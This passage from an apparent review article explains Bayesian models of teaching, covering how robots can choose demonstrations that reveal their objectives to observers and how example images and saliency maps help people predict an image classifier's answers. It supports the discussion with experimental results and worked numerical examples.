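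Choosing at random between lists of examples gives limited protection against a wrong model of the person. Suppose one list teaches only people who infer objectives and another teaches only people who copy. Tossing a coin between them gives everyone an even chance of learning, while always showing the same list gives one kind of person no chance. But if the robot can estimate how common each kind of person is, choosing at random can't raise its average success, because the average success of several lists is never higher than that of the best one.

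The rule works better as a description of human teachers, who don't all choose the same examples. The theory predicted the patterns in the examples students chose in two experiments. In the first, 18 students taught an imagined learner the position of a rectangle by marking points on a board. After adjusting for area, 87 percent of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, and nearly all the points they placed outside were near its edges. In the second, 28 students chose three lines to convey a range of lengths, and nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one.

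### An observer who knows the examples were chosen

To teach someone what even numbers are, a person could truthfully offer 2, 2 and 2 as examples, but Ho and Griffiths point out that 2, 4 and 6 would be more helpful. To model a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help, Shafto and colleagues put the teacher's rule into Bayes' rule as the likelihood:

$$P_{\text{learn}}(\theta \mid X) = \frac{P_{\text{teach}}(X \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P_{\text{teach}}(X \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

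The two formulas are circular, since the teacher's choice depends on what the learner will conclude, which depends on how the teacher chooses. One way to solve them is to start with examples that come up at random, calculate what a learner would conclude from them, then what a helpful teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose a passenger thinks a car is equally likely to be hasty or cautious. The car can show one of two examples, in which it either passes a slow truck or stays behind it. A cautious car never passes. A hasty car passes whenever there is room, which is half the time, and the passenger can't see whether there is room. One round then has three steps:

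1. If the examples come up at random, a hasty car stays behind with probability 1/2 and a cautious car always does. A passenger who sees the car stay behind gives "hasty" a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1), or 1/3.
2. A hasty car that chooses its example for this passenger compares a belief of 1 after passing with a belief of 1/3 after staying behind. With an $\alpha$ of 1, it stays behind with probability (1/3)/(1 + 1/3), or 1/4.
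3. A passenger who knows that the car chooses this way, and who sees it stay behind, gives "hasty" a probability of (1/4)/(1/4 + 1), or 1/5.

| Example | Hasty car, at random | Cautious car, at random | Belief in "hasty" | Hasty car, choosing | Cautious car, choosing | New belief in "hasty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the truck | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays behind | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/5 |

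Further rounds lower the last figure to 1/7, then 1/9, and eventually to zero. The passenger is then certain that a car that stays behind is cautious, because a hasty car would have demonstrated passing.

### Whether a robot should count on this

An observer who reasons in this way needs fewer examples. Suppose the observer thinks the delivery robot's mud cost is 1.5, 3 or 6, and the robot makes the two-action detour in example A. If the observer thinks the situation came up by chance, they can't tell whether the cost is 3 or 6. But a robot with a cost of 6 could have shown a four-action detour in B's situation, which a robot with either of the other costs wouldn't make. An observer who knows that the robot shows only its single most revealing example can therefore conclude that the cost is 3. This saves the robot one example, but an observer who doesn't follow this reasoning still assigns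 only a 50 percent probability to a cost of 3.

Taken to an extreme, such an understanding becomes a code. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher and learner who share a numbering of all possible concepts and examples, so the teacher can convey the seventh concept by showing the seventh example. Theorists call this collusion and try to rule it out, though they have no agreed definition of it. A passenger would not know the numbering, so could not learn from such an example.

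People draw stronger conclusions when they believe that someone chose the examples to help them. Shafto and colleagues showed 84 people three lines as examples of a category. Those told that a teacher had picked the lines expected the category to cover a narrower range of lengths than those told that the lines were a random sample.

People seem to need practice to make harder inferences. In the rectangle game, and in an experiment where 86 students worked out how three variables affected one another, some students taught before they learned from a teacher. These students showed all seven effects the theory predicts, while those who hadn't taught but knew that a teacher had chosen their examples showed only four. Few passengers have taught a car's objective, and they may not realize that the car chose what it showed them unless someone tells them.

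### When people teach the robot

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer when people teach and a robot learns. A literal teacher $T_0$ simply pursues the objective, and a literal learner $L_0$ assumes that the teacher is doing this. A pedagogic teacher $T_1$ chooses behavior that will inform the literal learner, and a pedagogic learner $L_1$ assumes that the teacher is doing that. If $U$ is the payoff that teacher and learner share, such as the accuracy of what the learner concludes, then

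$$U(T_1, L_1) \ge U(T_1, L_0) \ge U(T_0, L_0) \ge U(T_0, L_1).$$

The first inequality holds because $L_1$ is the best response to $T_1$. The second holds because $T_1$ does at least as well as $T_0$ with a literal learner, and the third because $L_0$ is the best response to $T_0$. A learner who mistakes ordinary behavior for teaching therefore never does better, and usually does worse, than one who interprets actual teaching literally.

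The car and truck example follows the same order. The table gives the average squared gap between the passenger's belief that the car is hasty and the truth (1 if it is hasty, 0 if it is cautious), assuming hasty and cautious cars are equally common.

| How the example comes about | What the passenger assumes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The car chooses it | The car chose it | 0.10 |
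| The car chooses it | It came up by chance | 0.11 |
| It comes up by chance | It came up by chance | 0.17 |
| It comes up by chance | The car chose it | 0.18 |

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of learner on paths that 60 people had produced for *Showing versus Doing*. The participants crossed grids with three colors of tile. Each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible objectives. One group only had to earn points. The other group knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot paired with people who weren't teaching did significantly worse than the literal robot paired with people who were teaching.

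Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Part of the reason is that not everyone teaches as the pedagogic model assumes. The literal model fit 30 percent of the would-be teachers better. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, but this was still higher than the literal robot's, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

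Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's paths better did not help. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with nine invented observations of two hidden states. One model makes the observations four times as probable as the other does, but when each model is used to infer the hidden states, it gives the correct set a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse predictor. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second figure, but the conclusion holds.)

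When the robot is the teacher, the proof applies to the passenger's choice between taking the car's behavior at face value and treating it as a lesson. It doesn't say which kind of passenger the robot should plan for, but a short extension does if the robot always picks the best list. Let $T_1$ now be the best lesson for a literal observer, and $T_2$ the best lesson for an observer who expects $T_1$. Then

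$$U(T_1, L_1) \ge U(T_1, L_0) \ge U(T_2, L_0).$$

The second inequality holds because no lesson suits a literal observer better than $T_1$. A robot that plans for a literal observer and meets a pedagogic one therefore does at least as well as a robot that makes the opposite mistake. For example, the delivery robot teaches both kinds of exact observer if it shows both A and B, but only the pedagogic one if it shows A alone.

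The extension does not cover a robot that draws its lists at random, and it assumes that the pedagogic observer updates perfectly and knows exactly how the robot chooses. Real people won't do either. Planning for a literal observer is still the better default, because the robot can then succeed even if the person doesn't guess its teaching strategy.

### From a robot's objective to a classifier's answer

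The teaching rule doesn't require the target to be an objective. It can also be the answer of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories. If the classifier puts image $x^*$ in category $c^*$, the teacher looks for a set $D$ of training images that would lead a learner to the same answer:

$$P_{\text{teach}}(D \mid x^*, c^*) \propto P_{\text{learn}}(c^* \mid x^*, D).$$

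The explanation succeeds if a person can predict the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) applied this to ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs. To calculate the right-hand side, they needed a modeled learner, and they used almost the same network with a new final layer that can learn a category from two images. This learner compares how well the target image fits each pair of examples. If the image fits two pictures of flagpoles three times as well as two pictures of barns, the learner answers "flagpole" with probability 0.75.

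Using a network in place of a person assumes that people see two images as similar whenever the network represents them similarly. This is a strong assumption, since the reason for explaining a classifier is that it may respond to features people wouldn't use. The modeled learner is also literal, meaning it ignores the fact that someone chose the examples. The researchers used the teaching rule mainly to score sets. They counted a set as helpful if it gave the classifier's answer a probability above 0.8, rather than drawing sets in proportion to their scores.

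An explanation can also consist of parts of an image, as in a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected a classifier's answer. To make one, Yang and colleagues covered an image with 1,000 random masks and recorded the probability the classifier assigned to its answer under each. They then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the answer probable. The learner in this calculation is the classifier, so the map involves no assumption about how people see.

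### People expect the classifier to agree with them

Yang and colleagues tested these explanations on 631 people, who each saw 150 photographs and predicted which of two categories the classifier would pick for each one. The classifier categorized 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. Without explanations, people mostly predicted that it would pick the correct category, as if they expected it to classify the photographs as they would. The researchers call this belief projection. The table compares 76 people who saw no explanations with 66 who saw helpful example images and saliency maps.

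| Photographs | Correct predictions without explanations | With images and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (50) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong (100) | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All (150) | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations helped people notice the classifier's mistakes but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers. If people predicted mistakes and correct answers as accurately as they did in this test, explanations would lower their overall accuracy unless the classifier was wrong more than about 36 percent of the time. For a classifier that errs on one photograph in ten, their accuracy would fall from 80 to 75 percent. People might behave differently if mistakes were rarer, but we can't assume that the result of this test holds for an accurate classifier. The score of 55 percent is also modest for a choice between two options, since someone who recognized every photograph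 and always predicted a mistake would have scored 67 percent.

The effect of familiarity is further evidence of belief projection. When people were more familiar with the categories, they were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its mistakes. Saliency maps weakened both effects, which suggests that the maps made people less likely to assume that a photograph easy for them would be easy for the classifier.

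In Bayesian terms, belief projection is the observer's prior. Huang and colleagues started their modeled observers with equal probability on every candidate objective, but a passenger may well start by assuming that the car drives as they would. Suppose a passenger who drives cautiously gives "hasty" a probability of 20 percent, then sees the car merge ahead of another car. With the earlier likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2, their belief in "hasty" rises to 53 percent, compared with 82 percent for someone who starts at even odds. A robot that ignored this prior would stop teaching too early. Nobody in these studies watched a robot, so researchers still need to test whether people project their own driving style in this way.

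Saliency maps made people better at predicting the classifier's mistakes but worse at predicting its correct answers. Adding example images had no significant effect overall. Helpful examples led to better predictions than randomly chosen ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong (p = 0.08).

The modeled learner had the same limitation. The probability it gave to the classifier's answer predicted people's performance when the classifier was right, but had no detectable relation to their performance when the classifier was wrong (p = 0.89). The example images helped most with unfamiliar categories, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they taught people what those categories look like. If so, people may have learned to recognize a silky terrier and kept assuming that the classifier would too, which would improve their predictions without teaching them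 anything about how the classifier works.

### Diagnosing a collapsed lung

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried the method with seven radiology residents and a medical student, who checked chest x-rays for pneumothorax, air around a lung that can make it collapse. For each x-ray, they gave their own diagnosis, studied four other x-rays with the AI's diagnoses and saliency maps, saw the saliency map for the original x-ray, and then predicted the AI's diagnosis.

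The modeled learner was much simpler than the one for photographs. Its four parameters set how strong the signs of pneumothorax must be, and how much of the image they must cover, before it gives a positive diagnosis. The researchers drew 10,000 sets of four x-rays at random and used one that led this learner to assign a probability of at least 99.9999% to the AI's answer.

On average, participants correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis on six of eight x-rays. The AI was wrong on four of the eight, so someone who diagnosed every case correctly and expected the AI to agree would have scored four. Folke and colleagues conclude that the explanations worked. But the study had no group without explanations, and participants could have inferred the AI's diagnosis from the maps without learning anything from the four examples. Each map showed the AI's estimate of the probability of pneumothorax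 at each pixel, so a large bright area strongly suggested a positive diagnosis.

In a second task, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They certified it in 72 percent of the cases where it was right and 39 percent of those where it was wrong. Their decisions mostly followed whether they agreed with the diagnosis, which doctors can judge without an explanation, so this gap doesn't show that the explanations led to well-placed trust. Adding the four examples to the saliency map made no reliable difference, though with eight participants the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

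### Predicting how people read a saliency map

Three of the researchers, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), later criticized their own modeled learner in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They point out that the neural network's predictions correlated only weakly with people's answers, and that the model left out belief projection even though the experiment was about it. They replaced the network with a theory of how a person interprets a map.

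According to the theory, people compare the classifier's map with the one they would have drawn themselves. If $e$ is the classifier's map and $e_c$ is the map a person would draw to justify category $c$, the likelihood is

$$P(e \mid c, x) \propto e^{-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e,\, e_c))}.$$

The similarity is 1 when the two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 when they share no highlighted pixels. The likelihood is the soft likelihood from the robot models, with one minus the similarity as the distance. Its exponential form comes from Roger Shepard's work on generalization. He found that people extend what they know about one thing to another less as the two become less alike.

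Suppose a photograph shows a barn with a weathervane, and a person thinks the classifier has an 80 percent chance of labeling it "barn" and a 20 percent chance of labeling it "flagpole". The classifier's map highlights the weathervane. This map has a similarity of 0.3 to the map the person would draw for a barn and 0.8 to the one they would draw for a flagpole. With $\lambda = 4$, the likelihoods for "barn" and "flagpole" are in the ratio 0.06 to 0.45, and the person's belief in "flagpole" rises from 20 to 65 percent.

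The researchers measured each part of the theory on different people. They used 89 photographs, of which the classifier got 30 right and 59 wrong. They took the prior from 41 people who predicted the classifier's answers without seeing its maps. They averaged drawings by 65 people for the correct categories and by 72 people for the alternatives. Then they compared the theory's predictions with the answers of 46 people who saw the maps, fitting only $\lambda$ to those answers.

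The predicted and actual accuracy for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86. The prior may account for much of that, since it came from people answering the same questions about the same photographs. Adding the likelihood improved on the prior alone (p = 0.006), which is a better test of the likelihood than the correlation. The theory also did better than a version that added up the differences between maps pixel by pixel (p = 0.02) and a version in which belief didn't steadily fall as the maps became less alike (p = 0.003). The researchers had registered all three comparisons in advance, but not the correlation.

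The researchers excluded people whose drawings differed too much from the average, which removed 95 of 160 participants for the correct categories. They took such differences as a sign of inattention, but some of those people may have had their own ideas about which parts of an image matter. The theory therefore describes a typical reader of saliency maps and may fit unusual readers poorly.

The maps raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on photographs the classifier got wrong. On those it got right, accuracy fell by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Across all 89 photographs, accuracy rose by 8 points on average but fell on 33 of them, and the theory captured both the gains and the losses. A designer could therefore use the theory to withhold a map likely to mislead people.

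To use the theory now, a designer would first have to collect drawings for every photograph and category. Yang, Folke and Shafto acknowledge that this limits the theory's use until a program can approximate the drawings. They used the theory only to predict how people would respond to existing maps. To test whether it can guide teaching, researchers could use it to choose maps for a new group of people, then compare that group's predictions with those of people who see every map.
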